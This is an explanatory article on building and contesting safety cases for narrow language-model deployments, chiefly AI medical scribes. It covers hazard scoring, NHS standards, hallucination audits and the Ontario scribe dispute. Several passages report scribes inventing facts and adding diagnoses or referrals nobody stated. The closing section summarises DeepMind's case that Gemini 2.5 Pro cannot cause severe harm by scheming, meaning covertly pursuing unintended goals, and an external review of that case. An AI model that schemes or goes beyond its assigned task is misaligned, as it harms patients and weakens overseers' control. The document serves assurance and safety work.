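# Safety cases for deploying language models in narrow domains: how they are built and how they are contested

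## What a deployment safety case is and who relies on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in the 1960s, and defence, offshore oil and the railways later took it up. Researchers and companies now apply it to artificial intelligence. A deployment safety case covers an AI system intended for a specific job, such as a language model that writes up clinic visits or one that renews repeat prescriptions. Whoever decides whether to switch the system on uses the case to make that decision. The people affected by the system also depend on the case, whether or not they ever see it.

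The definition of a safety case that engineers cite most comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) quotes it as requiring the case to justify calling a system "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". "Acceptably" means that some risk will remain and somebody has to decide how much of it to tolerate. "Specific" means that the case applies only to the use and setting it was made for. A good case for a note-writing tool in a quiet family doctor's surgery is weak support for using the same tool in an emergency department, where several people talk at once.

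### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a primary school wants to walk 30 nine-year-olds to the swimming pool every Tuesday morning. The head teacher claims that the walk is acceptably safe for these children, on this route, at this hour, with three adults. A claim must be something that could turn out false, so "we take safety seriously" would not count. The evidence is what a sceptical parent could check: a count of cars at the one road crossing, the adults' first-aid certificates, and the headcounts from two trial walks.

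The argument connects the two, roughly as follows. The serious dangers on this route are traffic, a child straying and a child falling ill. The class crosses only at the lights, with an adult standing in the road. The adults count heads at fixed points, and one of them can give first aid. The remaining danger is no greater than on the walk these children already make to school.

People tend to leave out the argument. Without it, someone reading a folder with a car count and some certificates has to guess why those are the right documents, however reassuring they look, and can't object to the reasoning because it isn't written down.

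The same walk illustrates the other terms. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as thirty children standing at the edge of a busy road. A safeguard is a measure that should prevent or reduce the harm, such as the lights and the adult in the road. Safety standards usually call this a "control", but scientists use that word for part of an experiment, so "safeguard" is clearer. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, such as the risk that a driver runs a red light. A non-use boundary is a statement of the conditions under which the case no longer holds, and so nobody should rely on it. The school might state that its case does not cover walks in fog, walks with fewer than three adults, or walks with the nursery class.

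A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step that links them. Suppose a parent points out that the school counted the cars during the holidays. This is a good defeater because it identifies the weak evidence and the head teacher can respond to it, for example by counting again in term time. A general feeling that roads are dangerous is too vague to be a defeater. Contesting a safety case mostly means looking for defeaters, and its author must then answer them or narrow the claim until they no longer apply.

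The same terms apply to an ambient scribe. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) describes these as products that use generative AI to turn speech directly into structured medical documents such as notes and letters. One hazard is that the scribe records a penicillin allergy when the patient was talking about her sister. The harm comes months later, when another doctor reads the record and picks a worse antibiotic. The obvious safeguard is that the clinician reads the note before filing it, and the residual risk is that a tired clinician misses the error. Hospital logs showing that clinicians approved long notes in four seconds would be a defeater. A non-use boundary might exclude consultations through an interpreter if nobody had tested the scribe on any.

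### How it differs from a model card, a score or a certificate

Buyers of AI products see model cards, benchmark scores and certificates more often than safety cases. A model card is a developer's short description of what went into a model, its intended uses, and how it did on some tests. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test questions. A certificate is a third party's confirmation that a product met a list of requirements on a certain date.

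Any of these can go into a safety case as evidence, but none of them contains the reasoning that links the evidence to a particular deployment. If a scribe gets 98% of words right on a benchmark, the hospital still needs to know whether the errors are in filler words or in drug names and doses, and whether the test recordings resembled those from its own clinics.

Safety cases exist because meeting a list of requirements is different from arguing for an outcome. After the fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, British regulators moved from checking compliance with rules to setting goals. The nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and each operator then had to show how its own plant met the goals. According to Habli and colleagues, the reasoning was that the people who build and run a system are best placed to work out how to make it safe, and that detailed rules fall behind in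 an industry that changes fast. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Industries have adopted safety cases because the method looks sensible. Habli and colleagues advocate it, but they acknowledge the critics' point that robust evidence for its effectiveness as a way of regulating is lacking. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 also highlighted the danger that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. At a minimum, the method puts reasoning in writing, where other people can challenge it.

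### What "narrow domain" means for a language model

A narrow domain consists of one task, a defined group of users and a known setting. For example, a hospital might deploy a scribe that drafts notes for doctors in its outpatient clinics. The deployment is narrow, but the underlying model is usually general-purpose and can also debug software, write poems and give opinions about chest pain.

This combination is awkward for safety engineering because most existing work addresses only one side of it. Engineers have long experience with safety cases for AI that has a clearly defined purpose, such as detecting pedestrians for a self-driving car. More recently, researchers on the most advanced AI models have asked whether a powerful general model is a threat in itself, regardless of where it is used, for instance because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Habli and colleagues argue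 that one case must combine both approaches and cover the whole system: the model, the ordinary software around it, the hardware and the people who operate it. They also offer a template for such a case. They define a general-purpose model as one whose makers did not explicitly consider the final system in which it would run, so a hospital cannot assume that anyone chose the training data or the tests with clinic notes in mind.

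A narrow domain makes the safety case easier to write because a team can list the hazards. For an AI medical scribe, a few clinicians can work out what might go wrong in a note. It might leave out a symptom, invent one, attribute to the patient something her daughter said, get a dose wrong, or end up in the wrong person's record. Their list will have gaps, but they can finish it, which nobody could do for a chatbot that answers whatever anyone types. A narrow task often has a baseline too. Doctors made errors in their own notes before hospitals used AI scribes, so a hospital can measure whether the new errors are worse.

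A language model can go beyond its task. The model behind a scribe can add a suggested diagnosis to a note that should only record what people said, and a bank's customer-service assistant may well answer a question about sleeping pills unless something stops it. Users also push the model beyond its task once they notice that it can do more. The safety case therefore needs an extra claim, that the system will stay within the job for which somebody analysed the hazards. In a safety case for a lift, this can be taken for granted. If the claim fails for a language model, the list of hazards no longer fits the system in use.

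### Who writes the case and who depends on it

The developer makes the model, or the product around it, and usually writes the first safety case. With language models, one company may train the model and another sell a product built on it, and the second may know little about how the first did its work. The deployer is the organisation that puts the product into use, such as a hospital, a bank or a public agency. The user operates the product, and the affected person bears the consequences of its output. In a clinic, the doctor is the user and the patient is the affected person. A customer who asks a bank's assistant a question is both. The regulator sets the rules and may demand to see the safety case.

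The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, groups people in much the same way. Its *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) has separate explainers for patients and the public, healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and industry.

These groups need different things from a safety case. A hospital reads the developer's case to decide whether to buy the product and what protections to add. A doctor may never read it but works under its assumptions, which often include that the doctor will catch the model's mistakes. The patient cannot check the case and bears most of the harm if it is wrong. The developer writes the case because it knows the product best, but it also earns money when others accept the case. This conflict of interest exists wherever a regulator sets goals and leaves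 the company to show how it meets them.

### England's two standards

England's health service explicitly divides the work between developer and deployer through two clinical risk management standards, which date from 2009 and are not specific to AI. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to run a proportionate process for managing clinical risk, maintain clinical safety documents and have a clinical safety officer in post throughout development. DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy and use these systems, including hospital trusts, family doctors' practices and social care providers, to assess and manage the clinical risks of the systems they bring in.

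Both sides therefore assess the same technology, but their documents do not duplicate each other. Concentric Health's *Clinical safety case report* is a published example of the manufacturer's document. The product is a digital consent application, which is simpler than a scribe, but the same format would work for either. The company logs hazards, assigns each to a risk category and sets out the measures that reduce the risk. Some of the hazards do not arise in every deployment.

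The customer's half builds on the manufacturer's. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* has the hospital list the company documents it has reviewed and keep its own hazard log, which covers local factors, local safeguards and residual risk. A manufacturer has no way of knowing, for example, that one hospital's clinic rooms have thin walls, or that half of its patients bring a relative who does most of the talking. The hospital adds new hazards as staff find them in live use, and it logs incidents separately.

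It is unclear how binding the standards are. NHS England's guidance for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as "legally required", but the background document for the national review states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards. In English public law, that broadly means a body must take them into account and needs a good reason to depart from them.

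Parliament has since provided stronger powers. An amendment in force since 7 July 2025 changes the duty for information standards from "have regard to" to "must comply", and another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows IT suppliers to be required to comply. The current versions of the two standards, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018 and are still subject to the "have regard to" duty. NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

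Those revisions are in preparation. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) listed the risks of AI among the reasons for the review. NHS England held eleven focus groups in the first half of 2025, and its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* invited public responses between 29 June and 11 September 2026. Until new versions appear, a hospital that buys a scribe works with standards from 2018, which NHS England concedes do not adequately address the risks of AI and ambient voice technology. The focus groups also judged enforcement insufficient and asked for stronger monitoring after launch. They still wanted the standards to remain mandatory and concluded that no existing alternative could replace them. Deployers will also meet the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which Shahidipour's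 *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026) compares with the English pair.

On 10 September 2026, a national commission set up by the MHRA reported that the regulation and assurance of healthcare AI must become more proportionate and cover a product's whole life and the whole system around it. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepts all 44 recommendations. If the government carries them out, a safety case that covers a product only up to its launch will look out of date.

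### Why most public examples come from healthcare

The two standards are a large part of the reason. England has expected hospitals and their suppliers to produce this kind of documentation since 2009, NHS England reports thousands of trained clinical safety officers, and some suppliers publish their documents. Medicine also had controlled trials, incident reporting and records that researchers could go back to before language models arrived. The car and aviation industries have strong traditions too, but much of the AI in their safety cases handles perception or steering rather than generating text. A law firm or retailer that uses a language model to answer enquiries generally has no comparable duty to write a safety case, and it tends to keep any testing private.

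The emphasis on healthcare matters for anyone applying the lessons elsewhere, because a safeguard that works in a clinic may have no equivalent in other settings. A trained professional is supposed to read what a hospital's AI scribe writes, and a mistake can later come to light in the medical record. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund, there is usually no such reviewer or record.

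## Building the argument from hazards to measurements

The example here is an imaginary family doctors' practice that wants to use an AI scribe, which transcribes the recorded consultation and then uses a language model to draft a note from the transcript. The practice's pass marks are also imaginary, but the measurements come from published research.

### The top claim and the hazards

The practice's top claim might be that the scribe is acceptably safe for drafting notes of face-to-face consultations in English, between one adult patient and one doctor, when the doctor reads and corrects every draft before filing it. Each of these conditions limits what the practice has to show. If the claim covered children, someone would also have to test consultations in which a parent does the talking.

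The practice then lists its hazards. The list will be better if doctors and receptionists describe the work as they do it, which may differ from the written procedure. In an intensive care example from Habli and colleagues, the procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug through a drip, but in an emergency the nurse may start on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later. Software that required the prescription first would hinder the nurse. In a family practice, the equivalent might be a doctor who changes the plan as the patient is leaving, after the recording has stopped.

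Four hazards are enough for the example: an invented fact, an important omission, a note in the wrong patient's record, and a model that goes beyond recording what was said, for instance by adding a diagnosis nobody in the room made.

### Scoring severity and likelihood

The practice scores each hazard for how bad the harm could be and how often it is likely to happen. It can borrow its scales from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which based them on standards for medical devices. The severity scale has five levels. The lowest is a minor injury or upset to one patient who soon recovers, the second highest includes the death of one patient, and the highest includes several deaths. A false statement that a patient has no drug allergies could kill that patient, so it belongs in the second-highest level even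 though most invented statements do far less harm.

Their likelihood scale runs from "very low", for errors in under 1% of cases, to "very high", for errors in over 90%. Everything between 10% and 60% counts as "medium". *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) has a much stricter scale, on which failures are "inevitable" above 5% and unlikely only below 0.01%. An error in 6% of notes is therefore "low" on the first scale and "inevitable" on the second. A reader who sees only "low" in a hazard log could badly misjudge the risk, so the log should also give the number.

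The stricter scheme, called failure mode and effects analysis, also scores the chance that a failure goes unnoticed. Engineers usually multiply the three scores to rank the hazards. The extra score is useful for a scribe because an omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to clinical text written by a model.

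The practice should score severity before it accounts for any safeguards. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician graded 178 failures of a system that reviews patients' medicines. The grade reflected the likely harm if someone followed the recommendation without further review. If the clinician had assumed that a pharmacist would step in, the grades would have depended on a safeguard that might not work.

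### Turning hazards into claims that can fail

"The draft might contain an invented fact" is true of every scribe, so no test could refute it. The practice has to replace it with a measurable claim and set the pass mark before seeing any results. In the tree below, a "major" error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, following Asgari and colleagues' definition.

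- Top claim: the scribe is acceptably safe for drafting notes in the stated setting.
  - Claim 1: the list of hazards is complete enough for this setting.
    - Evidence: the record of the hazard meeting, and incident reports from practices that already use the product.
  - Claim 2: invented facts rarely reach the patient's record.
    - Claim 2a: drafts contain no more than 2 major inventions per 100 notes.
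      - Evidence: clinicians check every sentence in a sample of drafts against the recordings.
    - Claim 2b: doctors correct at least 80% of major inventions before filing.
      - Evidence: a trial in which doctors review drafts that contain known errors.
  - Claim 3: important omissions rarely reach the record.
    - Claim 3a: drafts contain no more than 5 major omissions per 100 notes.
      - Evidence: clinicians go through the recordings for relevant facts that the drafts lack.
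    - Claim 3b: doctors restore at least half of these facts before filing.
      - Evidence: the same trial as for claim 2b.
  - Claim 4: notes go into the right patient's record.
    - Evidence: inspection of the filing software, and tests in which staff switch records in the middle of a consultation.
  - Claim 5: the scribe does no more than record.
    - Claim 5a: it cannot prescribe, order tests or send referrals.
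      - Evidence: a review of the software's permissions, and attempts to get round them.
    - Claim 5b: drafts contain no more than 1 diagnosis or cause per 100 notes that nobody stated.
      - Evidence: the same sentence check as for claim 2a.
  - Claim 6: the practice will notice if the product or its patients change.
    - Evidence: a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes, and monthly checks on a sample of notes.

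Together, the lower claims must be enough to establish the one above them. Claims 2a and 2b combine by multiplication. If drafts contain 2 major inventions per 100 notes and doctors miss one in five, 0.4 per 100 remain in the filed notes. A critic who thinks doctors merely skim their drafts can challenge claim 2b directly, and everyone can see how much of the case depends on it.

### What 12,999 checked sentences can support

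Asgari and colleagues took 25 mock consultations in primary care and had GPT-4 write notes from the transcripts. They did this in 18 experiments, most of which changed the prompt or the steps around it, producing 450 notes in all. They recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two doctors went through each note and its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

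The checkers found invented content in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged 84 of those (44%) to be major. Of the inventions, 43% were plain fabrications, 30% contradicted a clinically relevant fact, and 10% gave a condition a cause that the transcript didn't support. The checkers also found that the notes left out relevant content from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and they judged 286 of these omissions (16.7%) to be major.

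These percentages look small partly because they are calculated per sentence. The average note had 29 sentences, so the same results come to about 19 major inventions and 64 major omissions per 100 notes. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day would find five or six major inventions in the day's drafts. Major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one because omissions were much more common overall, even though, as Asgari and colleagues stress, an invention was more likely than an omission to be major.

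The pooled rate is a poor estimate for any particular product because it includes prompts that the team later rejected. Since 450 notes is exactly 25 for each of the 18 experiments, the rate also seems to include one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes and another that started from a deliberately bad note.

The audit provides the kind of measurement that claims 2a, 3a and 5b need. It provides no evidence for claim 2b or 3b, because its checkers had been asked to look for errors, unlike a doctor between patients. Finding out whether doctors catch mistakes in practice requires separate trials. The audit doesn't support claim 4 either, since the experiments involved no patient records system. The researchers also started from finished transcripts, so the results don't cover speech recognition errors, such as transcribing "fifteen" milligrams as "fifty". They tested only one model,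 a version of GPT-4 from 2023. A newer model may well do better, but the practice would have to measure that.

An independent repeat would also be useful. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product. The company paid the checkers £5 per note, which rewards speed. The transcripts and prompts are public, so another team could run the experiments again.

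Other researchers have since cited the 1.47% outside the context of mock visits to a family doctor. BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, cite it when discussing invented claims in AI therapy, although they acknowledge that no benchmark for such claims covers therapeutic conversation. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, of which two tested the model on data from outside the institutions that developed it and one analysed risks to patients.

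### What changing the prompt did

The separate experiments are more useful to the practice than the pooled rate. Each row below gives Asgari and colleagues' counts for notes on the same 25 consultations.

| Experiment | Major inventions | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: new template and stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: model lists the facts before writing | 25 | 47 | 188 |
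| 6: output in fixed data fields | 4 at most | 61 | 130 |
| 11: fixed data fields with more writing rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Experiment 5 shows that a sensible-sounding design can perform badly. The model extracted the facts before it wrote each note, and the notes contained an average of one major invention each. A safety case for a scribe therefore applies to a particular prompt as well as a particular model. If the supplier rewrites the prompt, somebody has to test claims 2a and 3a again.

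The table also shows why the practice has to set its limits before seeing the results, since a team that chose them afterwards could justify either product. Experiment 8 had 4 major inventions per 100 notes and experiment 11 had 8, so both exceed the practice's limit of 2. If the practice had chosen a limit of 5 after seeing these results, experiment 8 would have passed, and with a limit of 10 both would have. Experiment 11 did better on omissions, with no major ones compared with 40 per 100 notes in experiment 8.

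The best results probably overstate how well the prompts work. The team revised its prompts in response to errors on these 25 consultations and then measured the improvement on the same 25, so the prompts may suit those consultations better than new ones. With counts this small, the fall from 4 major inventions to 1 could also be due to chance. The practice needs to test the prompts on new consultations, ideally from its own clinics.

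### Residual risk and the non-use boundary

Suppose the practice runs those tests and its scribe only just meets claims 2a and 2b. If the practice files 50,000 notes a year, about 200 major inventions will enter its records each year. Many will harm nobody, because a later reader spots the mistake or never relies on the entry. Still, a named person has to accept that number, and they can understand what they are accepting better from "about 200 a year" than from "low" in a coloured risk matrix.

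The gaps in the evidence determine the non-use boundary. If the practice tested only the setting in its top claim, it should exclude consultations by telephone, through an interpreter or with a child, and clinics too busy for the doctor to read the draft. After a change of model or prompt, the practice should also not use the scribe until someone repeats the tests.

### Two general schemes

Teams that build such cases can start from the reusable templates in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which are based on a review of 112 studies. The paper sorts claims by what the safety depends on. An assertion-based claim states that the system is safe, either outright or compared with something else. A constrained claim, such as the practice's top claim, holds only within set limits. A capability-limited claim, such as claim 5a, relies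 on something the system cannot do.

Their catalogue of arguments includes layered safeguards, comparison with a baseline, risk estimates and compliance with a standard. Their types of evidence include tests, expert judgement, field data, formal proofs and studies of a model's internal workings. The categories overlap by design, so a team needn't spend long deciding where an item belongs.

The templates are most useful because they make a team write down the comparator or threshold, the quality standards for the evidence, and the events that should trigger a new test. Lee and colleagues chose these because the published cases often lacked them. Many cases claimed that a system was "no worse than" another without saying whether anyone had shown the other to be safe, and at most a tenth of the studies tied their claims to monitoring after launch. Claim 6 is included because, as Lee and colleagues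 point out, the company behind a model may update it without telling the people who built a product on it.

The other scheme is the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument from the University of York, where Habli and colleagues work. It has four linked parts. The ethical argument at the top covers who benefits, who bears the risk and how the team justifies the trade-offs. Below it, the system argument turns hazards into safety requirements for use both inside and outside the expected conditions. The other two parts cover the AI model itself, one for models trained for a single purpose and one for general-purpose models. A scribe may need both, because its makers have adapted a general-purpose model to a single job.

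Habli and colleagues want a reader to be able to trace each hazard to a technical decision. One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can injure the patient. The original model recommended a large, sudden change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians with the same patients. The team penalized such changes in training, and the rate fell to 8%. A practice that buys a scribe cannot retrain the model, but it can look for instructions in the prompt that address each hazard. For instance, the prompt in Asgari and colleagues' experiment 8 requires every note to state whether the patient has drug allergies.

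The two schemes fit together well because BIG sets out the structure of the whole case and Lee and colleagues supply parts for it. Habli and colleagues call for more case studies of real systems.

### Absolute, comparative and inability claims

Claim 2a is absolute because it puts the error rate below a fixed number. To support it, the practice needs a sample that resembles real use, a definition of error that the checkers apply consistently, and enough cases to rule out luck.

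A comparative claim states that the system is no worse than something else, usually current practice. It is attractive when nobody can say what rate would be tolerable. Habli and colleagues show both absolute and comparative requirements for a satellite that detects wildfires. The satellite must identify 95% of the active fires it passes over and raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month.

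Comparative evidence has to come from the same cases and the same checkers, who ideally don't know which notes the model wrote. The team also has to decide in advance how much worse a result can be and still count as "no worse". The one worked example in Lee and colleagues' paper shows how easily such a comparison goes wrong. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with GPT-4o 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

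That conclusion is too strong. Agreement between reviewers does not show that either is right, and an AI that shared the reviewers' prejudices would agree with them closely. The threshold is also muddled, because Lee and colleagues define it as the largest acceptable difference between the two pairs, 5 percentage points, but compare it with 2.8%, the AI pair's own rate. Under their definition, an AI pair that was inconsistent 8% of the time would pass, at nearly three times the human rate. They give no reason for choosing 5%.

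An inability claim, that the system cannot cause a certain harm, is the strongest kind. Passing a series of tests isn't enough to support it, because the system might fail the next one. Support requires a mechanism that rules out the harm and determined attempts to defeat that mechanism. Lee and colleagues distinguish between limits that engineers build around a model and limits that come from the model's own behaviour. For example, a scribe with no connection to the prescribing system has the first kind of limit, which an inspector can verify.

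Instructions in a prompt are much weaker. In experiment 3, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 in capital letters to add nothing that wasn't in the transcript, and warned it that every decision was a matter of life or death. The 25 notes still contained 4 major inventions and 5 minor ones. Claim 5b therefore gives a rate rather than stating that the scribe never adds a diagnosis.

Even a sound inability claim can cover less than it seems to. A scribe that cannot send a referral can still write one into the plan, and a receptionist may then act on it. The website AI Directory reports that some scribes examined in a 2026 audit in Ontario put made-up referrals for blood tests or therapy into their notes.

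### Who decides what is acceptable

The Ontario audit led to a public dispute, largely about pass marks. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised how it chose them. According to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, the approval process tested the scribes on two simulated visits, and all 20 made mistakes or left things out. Nine invented information about the patient, and 17 missed key details about mental health.

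These errors had little effect on approval. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a product's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%. Unless accuracy had its own minimum score, a scribe could score zero on it and still get 96% of the points. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting passing thresholds. Supply Ontario replied that its weighting was already appropriate.

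Will Falk, a health consultant in Toronto, objected in an interview with Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit had judged products from 2024, that the industry already knew they made things up, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He has a point about the products, since two simulated visits are weak evidence of how often today's scribes make mistakes. Tech Newsday reported that more than 5,000 physicians had joined the programme and that nobody had reported harm to a patient.

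But Falk's argument doesn't remove the need for a pass mark. If safety depends on the clinician's review, then the safety case rests mostly on claims such as 2b, and the purchaser should say how many errors that review must catch. Even a strict pass mark achieves little if vendors assess their own products. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026), physicians who use scribes themselves considered the most important finding to be that Supply Ontario had relied on what vendors reported about their own products, without independent checks.

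No one is obviously neutral enough to set the number. The developer has a conflict of interest, and the practice knows its patients but also wants its doctors to finish work on time. A regulator may have a say if the law treats the scribe as a medical device. Patients are seldom involved. Habli and colleagues would use the ethical argument to confirm that no group bears risk without any benefit, and would include affected people or their representatives in deciding the trade-offs.

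An average can hide that problem. Suppose the scribe makes 1 major invention per 100 notes for most patients, but 10 per 100 for the 5% whose accents it handles badly. The overall rate is 1.45 per 100, which passes a limit of 2. For therapy chatbots, BN and colleagues propose setting a limit in advance on how much worse the system may perform for any demographic group, and failing the system if it exceeds that limit for even one. The same rule would work for the scribe.

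### Whether current practice is a fair baseline

The practical reason for comparing an AI scribe with doctors is that a practice that rejects an imperfect scribe keeps the errors its doctors already make. However, it is difficult to find out how many errors they make.

Asgari and colleagues say that their best prompts beat human performance. They rely on an earlier study, which found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions in each note written by a person. Experiment 11 looks better on both counts, with 3 inventions in 25 notes and about 2 omissions per note, but the earlier study used different checkers and its own definition of an omission. For a fairer comparison, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts and checked them in the same way as the model's. The clinicians invented slightly more but left out less. Even this test differed from current practice, because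 the clinicians had a full transcript and no patient waiting for an answer.

Results elsewhere show that "as good as a doctor" is a different standard for each kind of document. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.52 for the model's, and also scored higher for patient safety. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, models adapted to the task invented information less often than human experts did. Both studies used models that are now old, so they don't establish how a current scribe would compare.

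A deeper objection is that the human baseline may itself be unsafe. Lee and colleagues note that many of the human processes used as baselines were never formally certified. If doctors' notes in some clinic are dangerously poor, a scribe that matches them is too. The scribe can also do harm on a larger scale, because a careless doctor affects one list of patients, while a flaw in a popular scribe can recur in every practice that uses the same version.

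The practice should therefore compare notes that doctors filed with the scribe's help against notes they filed without it, so that the result reflects both the doctors' corrections and the errors they missed. For most errors, "no worse than before" is a reasonable standard. For the few that could kill someone, such as a false statement that a patient has no allergies, the practice should also set an absolute limit, regardless of how often its doctors made the same mistake before.

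## What reviews of the written argument find

A careful reader can find faults in a safety case before anyone runs a test. The threshold in Lee and colleagues' procurement example was muddled, and scoring another thousand bids would not have fixed it. A review of the written argument is therefore evidence in its own right. It helps establish whether the conclusion would follow if all the measurements were correct, but it can't show how often a scribe records a nonexistent allergy.

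### Three kinds of defeater

Reviewers often write up their objections as defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, which differ in what they attack. (An assurance case is the same sort of document as a safety case, but it can also cover security or reliability.) They match the three general forms of attack on arguments that Prakken sets out in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*.

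Claim 2a from the imaginary practice is that the scribe's drafts contain no more than 2 major inventions per 100 notes. The evidence might be that clinicians checked a sample and found 1 per 100. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a doctor finding 6 per 100 in last month's drafts. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as learning that the clinicians skipped the recordings of long consultations. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the clinicians may have correctly measured a version of the scribe that the supplier has since replaced, which makes their figure weak support for a claim about the current version.

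Each kind of defeater needs a different repair. The practice can answer the undermining defeater by repeating the check, and the undercutting one by testing the new version. If the rebutting defeater proves correct, the practice has to improve the scribe or give up the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the general rule that the team either refutes a defeater with evidence or sustains it, and a sustained defeater requires a change to the argument or the system. The case is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

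### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter way to write and check a case. They want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the one above them must be true. Many real arguments fall short because they depend on an unstated assumption, which Assurance 2.0 requires the author to write down as a claim that needs its own evidence. In the practice's case, showing that four hazards are rare proves the scribe safe only if there isn't a fifth. Claim 1, that the list of hazards is complete enough, fills this gap, so a reviewer should spend a good deal of time on it.

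Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they describe divides the difference between these two probabilities by their sum. Suppose a scribe passes a test on two easy simulated visits, which 95% of safe scribes and 80% of unsafe ones would pass. The pass scores 0.15 divided by 1.75, or about 0.09, out of a maximum of 1. If a harder test passed 90% of safe scribes and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass would score 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgments. Asking the two questions is usually enough to show that reassuring evidence like the first test is weak.

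The third element is an organised search for defeaters, which the team records along with its answers to them. The team can also commission a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe, ideally written by different people. A counter-case is easier to write than a safety case because it needs only one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. Smaller doubts can remain if the team knows about them and has decided to accept them.

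Those smaller doubts add up quickly. If every step is deductive and the lowest claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each of the lowest ones. The practice's tree has nine lowest claims, so someone who is 95% sure of each should be only 63% sure that the scribe is acceptably safe. This calculation is more useful as a warning than as a measure of confidence. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 more elaborate ways of calculating confidence in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Bloomfield and Rushby report that all 12 could give implausible results after small changes to the inventors' own examples.

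### Six reviewers and Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The case concerns a general-purpose model used inside the company that made it, which is very different from a scribe used in a clinic, but it is useful here because outsiders have reviewed it in unusual detail.

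DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and "situational awareness", roughly a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. A model that lacked either ability therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind tested the model and concluded that it did not have both.

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic claim by claim, modelled the system, traced how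 it could cause harm, weighed the test results and developed three counter-cases.

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is broader than the evidence for it. The supporting argument covers only harm through scheming, in a loosely described internal deployment. Read literally, the claim also rules out severe harm that the model does openly or that a person causes by misusing it.

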